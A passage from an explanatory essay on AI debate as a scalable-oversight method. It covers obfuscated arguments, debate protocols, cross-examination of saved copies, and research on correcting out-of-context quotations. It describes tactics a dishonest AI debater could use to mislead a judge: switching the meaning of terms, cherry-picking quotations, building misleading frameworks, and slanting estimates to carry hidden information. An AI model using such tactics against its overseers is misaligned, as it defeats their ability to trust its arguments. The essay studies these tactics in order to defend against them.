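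Calculations and long chains of inference are a more direct source of this imbalance. Suppose the bridge report has an appendix with 200 measurements. The dishonest debater quotes them all accurately and uses them to calculate that the bridge can carry 60 tonnes, but the inspectors' summary gives a limit of 40. The honest debater can quote the summary and be confident that the calculation is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. The dishonest debater will reply that the inspectors must have made the mistake. The correcting sentence is easy to find and show, but explaining why the calculation fails may be beyond either debater.

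Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, and their judges could ask questions. Barnes and Christiano used neither quoted evidence nor questions from the judge, and they chose tricky problems to find out where debate fails. Michael and colleagues recommend watching for obfuscation in debates on harder questions.

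### Writing the whole argument down

When Barnes and Christiano described the problem on an online forum, a reader suggested a solution that resembles a debate with verified quotations. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge could understand, and read the other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from these arguments. The honest debater would quote either a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the honest debater quoted an unsupported statement, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences meant to support it.

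One of the researchers replied that this does work and was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down in full, and the original hope had been to check much larger ones by following a single branch. If every claim rests on two others and the argument has 40 levels, the lowest level contains about a trillion claims. A recursive debate would follow only one branch through those levels, but no debater could write out the whole argument first.

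This limit matters less for the source document, which already exists in full, than for the reasoning that connects the quotations to an answer. In the 200-measurement example, the dishonest debater would have to write out every step of its calculation. The honest debater could then go through the steps one by one instead of guessing which half to challenge.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves a formal version of this idea. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs to do an unreasonable amount of work. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

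The honest debater's work is limited because it can find even a cleverly hidden flaw by carrying out the same computation as its opponent and looking for a difference. The judge then checks only that one disputed step, as in the example of the million-step computation. A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power can invent more elaborate lies, but each one must still differ somewhere from the correct computation.

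People don't always agree about whether a step is correct, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgements as random, as if each question went to a person picked from a crowd. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater excludes a study and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

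This version works well only if small changes in people's judgements don't greatly change the final result. An average over many answers meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd doesn't, because changing any one answer changes the result. The more sensitive the result, the more human judgements the debate needs.

### Stability and the cost of finding a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of debate meant to keep the honest debater's work manageable without requiring anyone to write everything down. The first debater, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate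 continues with that claim until a human can judge what remains. The prover scores points for errors in the estimates only if it correctly predicts their direction.

This removes the reward for obfuscation. Suppose the prover divides a false conclusion into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably choose one of the nine true claims, for which the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate will be wrong by about one point. The prover can't earn much unless it knows where the estimator is badly wrong, and it doesn't know that when nobody can find the flaw in its argument.

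Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without doing vastly more computation, as long as each claim has only a few parts. Their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy exists. Constructing the strategy as the proof does requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way. The guarantee is also for the average over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on a particular one.

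An honest prover needs its argument to be stable. Otherwise, the estimator could cast great doubt on the conclusion by expressing a little doubt about each part. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all of 100 claims are true. If exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then the conclusion is certainly wrong even though each claim is 99 percent likely to be true.

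Formally, an argument is ρ-stable, for some number ρ (rho), if whenever each of its parts has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In the example of 100 claims, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of argument with one based on a majority of scientific studies. If two thirds of all studies support a drug, the majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, turn out to be wrong. Here ρ is 4.

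The protocol will reject a true conclusion if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the estimator can resist false arguments whether or not they are stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater divides its claim into parts and says which are true. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate then moves on to that part.

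Suppose the first debater claims that two thirds of the papers on a topic support an assumption, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counted as favourable must be wrong or not support the assumption, so checking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the debater instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong paper could overturn the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

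With ρ equal to 4 and three levels of argument, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 300 repetitions raise that chance to 99 percent. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything at the lowest level would require checking about 970,000 claims. The honest opponent has to understand the argument well enough to calculate where to look, but it doesn't need to know where the mistake is.

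This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one in prover-estimator debate holds only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol is also "instance-optimal", meaning that for a given problem no other protocol could need substantially fewer human judgements unless it used knowledge of how people make them. With *d* levels, the number needed grows at least as fast as ρ*ᵈ*. Better rules can therefore reduce the number of judgements needed to find a flaw only to a limit, and a sensitive argument still takes many to check.

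The theorems for all three protocols are about computations, not quotations. In a computation, everyone can agree in advance on how the smaller answers determine the larger one, and the theorems treat human judgement as the standard of correctness for the smallest questions. But in a debate over a document, the debaters often dispute whether the quoted passages support the answer at all.

Random checks might still help when a debater quotes many fragments. Suppose the dishonest debater says that its five quotations are all fair, and both sides agree that its answer is right if at least three of them are. If the answer is wrong, at least three must be misleading, so two chosen at random will include a misleading one at least 90 percent of the time. Checking only two would reduce the context the honest debater needs from 750 characters to 300. But an honest debater would be unwise to accept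 that rule when its opponent has chosen the quotations, because five sentences about a bridge's soundest spans can each describe one span fairly even if most of the bridge is rusting.

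## Can the dishonest debater change what the quotation was supposed to show?

An honest debater may find the right passage, have room to quote it, and still fail, because the dishonest debater can change the claim that the quotation was meant to support. In the load test example, the dishonest debater could retreat to saying only that the bridge passed in August. That abandons its original argument, but a judge who has forgotten why the debater quoted the sentence may think it has answered the objection.

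Naming a digit in advance largely prevented debaters in the digit game from changing what their evidence was supposed to show. But a debater who commits to a sentence can still reinterpret it later.

### The iceberg's displacement

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. The early debates had few rules, and dishonest debaters dodged questions. One debater was asked an awkward question about an iceberg of uneven density, pretended not to understand it, and asked a different question. The researchers then made each round focus on a single disputed claim, and debaters began to exploit the wording of the claims.

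One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The debater switched between the two meanings, claiming to have meant only the ice when the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and the ice and air together when the opponent denied that the water would spill.

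In general, the dishonest debater claims X and says that X implies its answer. X has one true reading and one false reading, and only the false one implies the answer. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give an example explanation that takes about 220 characters, in a game that limited a whole argument to 250. They found that explaining the switch didn't work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple idea. The judge also couldn't just rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because with so little space the honest debater was bound to be ambiguous too.

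A more careful judge wouldn't necessarily do better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and the listener can't tell which mistake is real by paying closer attention to their words.

Barnes and colleagues expect ambiguity in any debate that breaks a big question into pieces small enough to judge, because each piece loses much of the context that made its meaning clear. Quoting a document removes context in the same way. With a quotation budget, the judge doesn't have to read the whole report, but also doesn't see the sentences that would have settled what a phrase referred to.

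### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This was hopeless, because an opponent could always ask about something that wasn't on the list. The solution came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. The researchers called it cross-examination:

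1. The system saves a copy of a debater immediately after it makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent can ask that copy a question about the statement, in up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing what has happened in the debate since.
4. The opponent can show the judge the question and answer instead of making an argument of its own.

A statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant right after making it. The copy can't choose the more convenient meaning, because it doesn't know which step of the argument the opponent will attack. Human speakers usually have more warning. In American school debating, as *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes it, an opponent gets three minutes to question each speaker after an opening speech, but the speaker can tell where the questions are leading.

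Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debater who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that two of its five lie "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 counts. Cross-examination makes the debater say whether it does. If 5 counts, the debater has counted it in both halves of the range, and the halves no longer add up to its total. If 5 doesn't count, only one prime lies between 5 and 10.

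### Cross-examining a debater about a quotation

Suppose the bridge report contains this passage:

> The repair has held through two winters. The new coating shows no cracks. The bearings beneath it are still seized, so the deck cannot expand in hot weather.

The question is whether the bridge is safe in hot weather, and the correct answer is no. The dishonest debater quotes the first sentence and argues in two steps:

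- (1) The inspectors found that the repair worked.
- (2) If the repair worked, the deck can expand again.

If "the repair" means the coating, step 1 is true but step 2 is false. If it means work on the bearings, step 2 is plausible but step 1 is false. The honest debater could quote the last sentence against step 1, but the dishonest debater would reply that "the repair" meant the coating, which has held. That reply might win if the judge is deciding only whether step 1 is true.

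So the honest debater first asks a saved copy, "In step 1, does 'the repair' mean the coating or the bearings?" What it does next depends on the answers:

| The copy's answers | The honest debater's next move |
|---|---|
| Always the coating | Accept step 1 and attack step 2, since a new coating can't free a seized bearing |
| Always the bearings | Attack step 1 by quoting the sentence about seized bearings |
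| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Show the judge the contradiction |
| No clear answer | Rephrase the question, then quote the refusal if the copy still won't answer |

The rules let a debater ask the copy the same question several times, perhaps ten. If the copy chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance of ten identical answers would be 1 in 512.

Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. They concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

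Cross-examination establishes what the debater meant by "the repair", but nobody can question the inspectors being quoted. If the report didn't make clear which repair had held, the debaters would still have to argue about it from the rest of the text.

### Can a debater cherry-pick the answers?

A cross-examination answer is a kind of verified quotation. The judge knows the copy really gave it but doesn't see the other answers, and the rules explicitly allow the questioner to choose which one to show. This helps an honest debater catch an opponent that contradicts itself only occasionally, but it also lets a dishonest debater ask a reasonable opponent the same question ten times and quote the one careless reply.

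Several things protect the honest debater. It means one thing by its statement, so its answers should differ only in wording. The judge sees each question with its answer, which makes it harder for the opponent to present a reply as being about something else. The honest debater can object to whatever the opponent builds on the answer. The rules also allow questions about earlier cross-examination answers, so a debater can ask the copy that gave an unclear reply to explain it.

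An honest debater might also use one term in two senses, for example by letting x stand for 2 and then, after squaring it, for 4. A commenter on the write-up thought that showing context probably solves this, because the surrounding argument would make clear what x meant each time. Context doesn't help a debater who switches meanings to make a false argument work, because no consistent reading makes both steps true.

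These protections are good but probably not sufficient. If an honest model gives a clear and accurate answer 95 percent of the time, and its answers are independent, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Even at 99 percent, the chance is nearly 10 percent. Because Barnes and colleagues tell judges that a debater caught misleading them should lose, one bad answer could decide the debate. Another reader worried about a variant of the rules in which two conflicting answers lose the debate outright, because a debater could ask something so obscure that even an honest opponent might answer it differently each time.

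A simple improvement would be to tell the judge how many of the ten answers agreed with the one shown. If nine copies said "the coating" and one said "the bearings", the judge could treat the odd one as a slip, whereas an even split would suggest that the debater was avoiding a commitment. This would add only a few words for the judge to read, but the judge would still need a rule for deciding how much disagreement is suspicious.

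### True claims in a misleading framework

Sometimes every claim is clear and true, so there is no ambiguity for cross-examination to expose. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often divided a problem up in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is in good condition might divide the question into the paint, the railings and the lighting, and quote the report accurately on all three. The honest debater can check each quotation and find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the list leaves out the bearings.

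In the physics debates, the honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack a framework that its opponent had already made compelling. The researchers therefore changed the rules so that both debaters present their own arguments at the same time and then criticise each other's. Under these rules, the honest debater in the bridge debate could begin with the bearings instead of spending its turn on the railings.

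That still leaves a problem in debates that narrow to one claim per round, because the honest debater has to pick a claim to dispute and all of them are true. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano propose also asking in every round which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and argue that sound paint and railings don't make a sound bridge.

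A recent experiment suggests that a misleading framework can easily persuade AI judges. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models true statements about news events, selected to suggest a rumour that no single statement established. In one case, posts about a siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models accepted the suggested conclusion more than 65 percent of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent when five copies of a model took a majority vote, or when another model reviewed the evidence and the copies' reasoning.

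Nobody in that experiment argued the other side, so it resembles consultancy more than debate. The models also inferred the missing connection themselves, so no one had stated it or could be asked to defend it. In a debate, the honest debater could ask a copy of its opponent whether the 13 people were all hostages. If the copy said yes, the honest debater could demand a quotation that showed it. If the copy said no, the suggestion would no longer be convincing. But the honest debater can only do this if it notices the suggestion.

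Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They analyse a mathematical form of debate with cross-examination, in which the judge overlooks small errors in a debater's estimates. A debater can slant each estimate slightly without losing the debate, and over many rounds these slants can convey a substantial amount of information about something nobody is debating. They propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits the slant but gives the judge more work.

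### What cross-examination costs, and how well it has been tested

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only when a debater decides to show an answer. It is also easy to arrange for language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on doubly-efficient debate that the system doesn't need a second model, because it can put the question to the same model with the earlier debate messages removed. To question a debater about a particular statement, the system would presumably keep everything up to that statement and remove the rest.

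In theory, the benefit is large. Without cross-examination, the judge's work in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol grows with the amount of memory the disputed computation needs. With it, the judge's work grows only with the length of a single question to a human and, very slowly, with the number of steps. A debater can commit itself to something far too long for the judge to read, and the judge can check one detail. (In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for something else, the error-spotting method in the million-step example.)

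Training is a bigger concern. A dishonest debater does best if its copies give matching answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they can't secretly agree on one. If both choose rock, the other team can predict it and choose paper. If they choose at random, they match only a third of the time. The researchers think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one player would do better by switching. Models might therefore keep changing their behaviour during training instead of settling on honesty.

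Human debaters can't save copies of themselves, so they needed substitutes for those copies. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the original statement and replay it with that answer fixed. This depends on good faith, since a debater who was losing could keep going back. In another version, which the researchers hadn't tested, a teammate of the debater being questioned answers the same question, having seen the debate only up to the original statement. The questioner's teammate then tries to tell the two answers apart, and the questioner's team wins if the guess is right. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should demand the test.

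The practical evidence for cross-examination is thin. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to reach the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They relied mostly on small internal trials and published no accuracy figures, reporting only that the method seemed to help. In August 2020 Barnes was still looking for a few outsiders to try to break the protocol, and she expected them to find holes in the experimental rules. The following year she told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. She thought the rule change had fixed the problem of ambiguity, but the harder problem of obfuscated arguments remained.

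The team had also tried debates about texts that the judge could see only in short quotations, but moved to physics because they wanted questions that relied on concepts unfamiliar to the judge. Their published examples of cross-examination are therefore about icebergs and prime numbers. A disputed quotation may be an easier case, since the debaters can point to a fixed text. But the trials don't show how often cross-examination would stop a debater from changing its claim about what the quotation proves.

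## Does the judge notice the context and change their mind?

Suppose the honest debater has quoted the right passage in time, and the dishonest debater can no longer pretend to have meant something else. In the load test example, the judge has read about both the August test and the January one. The judge may still believe the bridge is safe all year, although the argument for debate assumes they will stop believing it.

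### Three ways to waste a good correction

The judge may not read the correction. Some judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment ended the debate after one round or overlooked a clear argument, even though they were volunteers who took the task seriously.

The judge may read the context and not see how it relates to the quotation. In the consultancy about *The Cool War*, the judge was told about the invoice in Pashkov's pocket, but couldn't have understood its significance without also knowing about the stolen car.

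Or the judge may fully understand the correction and still keep some of the first impression. This is the most worrying possibility, because neither more time nor a better explanation would obviously help.

A wrong verdict looks the same in all three cases. Researchers could tell them apart by asking judges afterwards what the added passage said and how it changed the meaning of the quotation. They could also show a second group the quotation and its context together from the start. If that group did better than judges who understood the context but saw it late, the first impression would be the cause.

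A lingering impression doesn't always change the verdict. Suppose judges who see only the August sentence are 80 percent confident in the wrong answer, and judges who see the whole passage at once are 20 percent confident in it. If judges who see the sentence first and the rest later end at 30 percent, the added context has removed 50 of the 60 points of difference. The remaining 10 points change the verdict only when the rest of the evidence is nearly balanced.

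### What psychologists have found about corrections

McGlone (2005), in *Quoted Out of Context*, studied what he called contextomy, or cutting a quotation so that it distorts what the speaker meant. He found that such a quotation can give people a false impression of the speaker, and that this impression can then affect how they read the same words even after they see them in context. So a debater who quotes the surrounding text may not fully undo the damage.

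Psychologists have studied the same problem with false statements and call it the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that paint and gas cylinders in a closet had caused the fire, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained features of the fire. They did so less if the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

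This suggests that an honest debater should explain what the quotation means as well as deny the opponent's reading of it. If the debater says only that the August test is not evidence about January, the judge has no other reading to replace the opponent's. The debater could add that the deck moves when the bearings are cold, if the report supports that.

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction vary widely. Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples totalling almost 7,000 participants. Corrections had a large effect, between 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations, but the misinformation's remaining effect was also large, between 0.75 and 1.1. More of it remained when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) analysed 32 studies with about 6,500 participants and found a much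 smaller remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when the correction came after a delay. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original misinformation. Two of these conditions favour correction in a debate, since it usually arrives within minutes and comes from the same document as the quotation. The other two hinder it, because the software has labelled the misleading quotation as verified and the dishonest debater can keep repeating it.

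Most corrections do help. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, combined 65 studies with more than 23,000 participants and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. Corrections that gave people a coherent alternative account worked better than those that only checked facts, which fits the warehouse experiment.

Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas the misinformation had increased them by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, which is much longer than a debate judge needs to remember a correction before giving a verdict.

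Notes that add missing context are closer to what an honest debater does. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) showed 1,810 Americans social media posts with different kinds of fact-check. Compared with simple warnings that a post was misleading, people put more trust in notes that explained the context, and these notes helped them identify misleading posts. A debater who quotes the missing words will probably do better than one who only accuses the opponent of cherry-picking.

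These experiments differ from debate in ways that could matter. Fact-checkers usually present themselves as neutral, while the judge knows that each debater wants to win. Fact-checkers also rarely face an opponent who immediately defends the original impression. Most of the studies corrected false statements, but a cherry-picked quotation is accurate, so the judge has to reinterpret it rather than reject it. That could be easier, because the judge doesn't have to forget anything, or harder, because the quotation is still on the screen with its verified label.

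### How American courts complete a quotation

Courts have a rule for misleading excerpts that is largely about timing. In the United States, this rule of completeness is Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When one party presents a statement or an excerpt from one, the opponent can insist on immediately adding the rest of it, or a related statement, if that material "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025).

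The committee that drafts the rules gives the example of a murder suspect who says he owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution presents only the first half of his statement, the jury will think he admitted to owning the weapon at the time of the crime. Rule 106 lets the defence require the second half to be presented too.

Until December 2023, the defence could fail even in a case as clear as this. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Some courts let a party present a misleading part of a statement and then object that the rest was hearsay. In a 2021 report reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025), the committee argued that a party who misleads the court in this way forfeits the right to object. The 2023 amendment adopts that position and extends the rule from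 writings and recordings to all statements, including unrecorded conversations.

Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the committee's final note on the amendment. According to the note, a party who wants to add an unrecorded remark must first provide evidence that someone made it. Debaters who quote a document don't have this problem, because software can check the added text as easily as the original quotation.

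Bouck (2025) explains in *Two Rules of Completeness* that under the older common law, the other side had to wait for its own turn to supply the missing part. Rule 106 lets it interrupt. The original committee note, reproduced in the legal database Casemine, gives two reasons for the rule: taking something out of context creates a misleading impression, and repairing that impression later in the trial may not be good enough. Bouck also quotes a 1988 Supreme Court opinion about the danger that an excerpt will cause prejudice that later evidence cannot repair.

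The committee's and the Court's worry about delay fits what Walter and Tukachinsky found and is close to McGlone's finding about restored quotations, although neither body was reporting an experiment. In practice, trial judges can also admit the missing part later.

Courts limit what the other side can add. The committee's note restricts the rule to cases where a party has created a false impression of a statement and the added material corrects it. Material that only contradicts the statement doesn't qualify, so if a defendant first denied a crime and later admitted it, the prosecution can present the admission without the earlier denial. Temple Law School's *Rule 106* cites a 1982 appeals court decision that set a similar limit, requiring the added parts to be relevant and to clarify what the court has already admitted.

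The boundary is hard to draw. Bouck distinguishes a narrow standard, which admits only what is needed to clarify the excerpt, from a broad one, which admits whatever the jury needs to understand it fairly. He describes a murder case in which prosecutors played parts of a recorded interview to show that the suspect looked remorseless. An appeals court applied the narrow standard and upheld the decision to exclude other parts in which he cried. But the trial judge had also offered to play the jury the entire recording, which makes sense only under the broad standard.

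A debate could borrow the rule by letting each debater add up to 160 characters from the same document to an opponent's quotation before the judge sees it. The addition wouldn't count against the debater's own quotation budget. In the load test example, the judge would read about August and January together and never form the false impression.

The difficulty is deciding what the opponent may attach to a quotation. In a jury trial, the trial judge can look at the whole statement before the jury hears any of it, then decide what fairness requires. The judge in an AI debate hasn't read the document and so is in the jury's position. With no one to screen the additions, the dishonest debater could attach distracting text to every honest quotation. A strict character limit would keep the distractions short, but it would also rule out longer corrections. The story experiments had no such rule,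 so they don't show whether it would improve verdicts.

### The same debates before people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study from October 2026, measured what judges believed before and after a debate, which makes it possible to count how many changed their minds. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and quantum computers, with ten questions on each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They had no hidden document to quote from.

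The researchers collected 507 judgements from people across five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, 92 people each judged one debate, and their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). Another 80 people went through a consultancy instead, and their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The percentages for the debates correspond to these numbers of people:

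| Before the debate | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (38 people) | 34 | 4 |
| Wrong (54 people) | 19 | 35 |

Debate corrected almost five people for every one it misled, which is good evidence that people can change their minds when they hear both sides. But about two thirds of those who started with the wrong answer kept it, even after a capable model argued against it for three turns.

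Inattention probably explains only part of this. The researchers recruited about 690 people and removed some, including those who failed a question about the content or finished too quickly, so those who remained had read at least some of the debate. Judges who skim might well do worse, and a developer can't always discard their verdicts.

Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence by 16 points, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without improving their accuracy. In debates, confidence rose by about ten points. An opponent therefore seems to make judges more accurate and to limit how much unjustified confidence they gain.

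The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is far below the 84 and 88 percent that human judges reached in the debates about hidden stories. One reason may be the lack of verified quotations. In a debate about American aviation policy, one side said that Concorde began passenger service in 1976, while the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. The judge had no way to check either statement. With verified quotations, the judge at least knows that the words offered as a correction come from the source.

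The models did less well. Compared with its accuracy from prior knowledge alone, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 percent, but still only to 20.2 percent. These results may understate how readily the models change their answers. Their instructions told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if given strong enough reasons, and a model might have prioritized the first part.

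Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped model judges a lot. The researchers think the difference arises because debate works best when it gives the judge missing information, and less well when it has to overturn an existing belief. A cherry-picked quotation involves some of both, because the judge doesn't know the document but has already formed an impression from the quotation by the time the correction arrives. The story experiments are the closer comparison because their judges started out knowing nothing about the answer. A first impression from a quotation may also be weaker than a belief the judge already held before the debate.

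Hu and colleagues misled most of the models they tested by showing them selected true statements. Their work shows how easily a model can reach an unsupported conclusion by itself. In one example, posts said that a police officer was present when an attack began, and later posts reported that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. The models were often highly confident in such conclusions.

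Chan and colleagues found that misinformation is harder to correct when people have come up with their own reasons for believing it. If models are similar, a debater could do better by letting the judge draw the false conclusion than by stating it. Hu and colleagues' experiment had no opposing debater, though, so it doesn't show whether one could have corrected the impression.

### Order, length and tone

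A model judge might also respond to features of an argument unrelated to its content. Earlier work found that when debaters speak in turn, the judge may favour the second speaker. In the October 2026 study, both sides therefore wrote simultaneously, and the judge saw each debate in both orders. A preference for the latest speaker would help whoever spoke last, whether that was an honest debater correcting a quotation or a dishonest one replying to the correction.

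Length can also sway a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded answers by repeating points in different words. Two of the models they tested as judges preferred the padded version more than 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10 percent. All three models are old, and the gap between them suggests that better judges are harder to fool this way. Most debates also limit the length of each turn, which removes much of the opportunity to pad.

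Tone is harder to control. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Kümpel, 2026) tested how 18 open models responded to information written in different styles. Commands, formal language and appeals to authority were particularly persuasive, while hedged statements and reports of what someone believes were particularly unpersuasive. The experiment wasn't a debate, and the largest model had about 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

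If debate judges share this tendency, honest debaters would be at a disadvantage. A careful correction often contains a hedge, such as "this probably refers only to the August test", while the dishonest debater can present its quotation as the inspectors' official finding and tell the judge to accept it. Quoting the correcting text directly would help, because the honest debater could then sound confident and still be accurate.

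### Helping the judge pay attention

The simplest remedy for judges who stop too early is to require a second round. This ensures that the judge sees at least one reply, though they might not read it carefully. Extra turns brought no gain in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues or Parrish and colleagues, so requiring a second round in every debate may waste the judge's time.

It might be better to require judges to check the context only when they are unsure. In the October 2026 study, human verdicts in a combined sample of debates were right 61 percent of the time, and 74 percent of the time when the judge was at least 75 percent confident. Confidence is a useful signal, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts were wrong, and a judge misled by a vivid quotation may feel very sure.

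Using several judges also helps, up to a point. If three judges each have an independent 70 percent chance of taking in a correction, a majority will take it in 78 percent of the time. At least one will take it in 97 percent of the time, and that judge could in principle alert the others.

The researchers tested both voting and discussion. To test voting, they grouped existing verdicts into 72 panels of three, each made up of people who had judged the same debate. Majority voting raised the panels' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion did not improve accuracy; people who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking and 62.2 percent afterwards.

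Discussion among model judges sometimes did harm. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18 percent of the time. So if only one judge noticed the context, the others might persuade that judge to give up the right answer. Panels of seven judges built from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent through discussion, but these judges also had different assigned personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

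If a certain kind of quotation misleads nearly everyone, adding judges makes the panel more likely to reach the wrong verdict. This matters for the safety case described earlier, which requires that consistent errors in human judgement stay small.

Training could also help judges recognise the problem. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned people in advance that corrected information can continue to influence them. Explicit warnings, in the words of their title, "reduce but do not eliminate" the effect. Debate judges could receive a similar warning, practise on real cherry-picked quotations and get feedback on their verdicts. The October 2026 study used untrained judges, so its results may understate how well judges could do with training.

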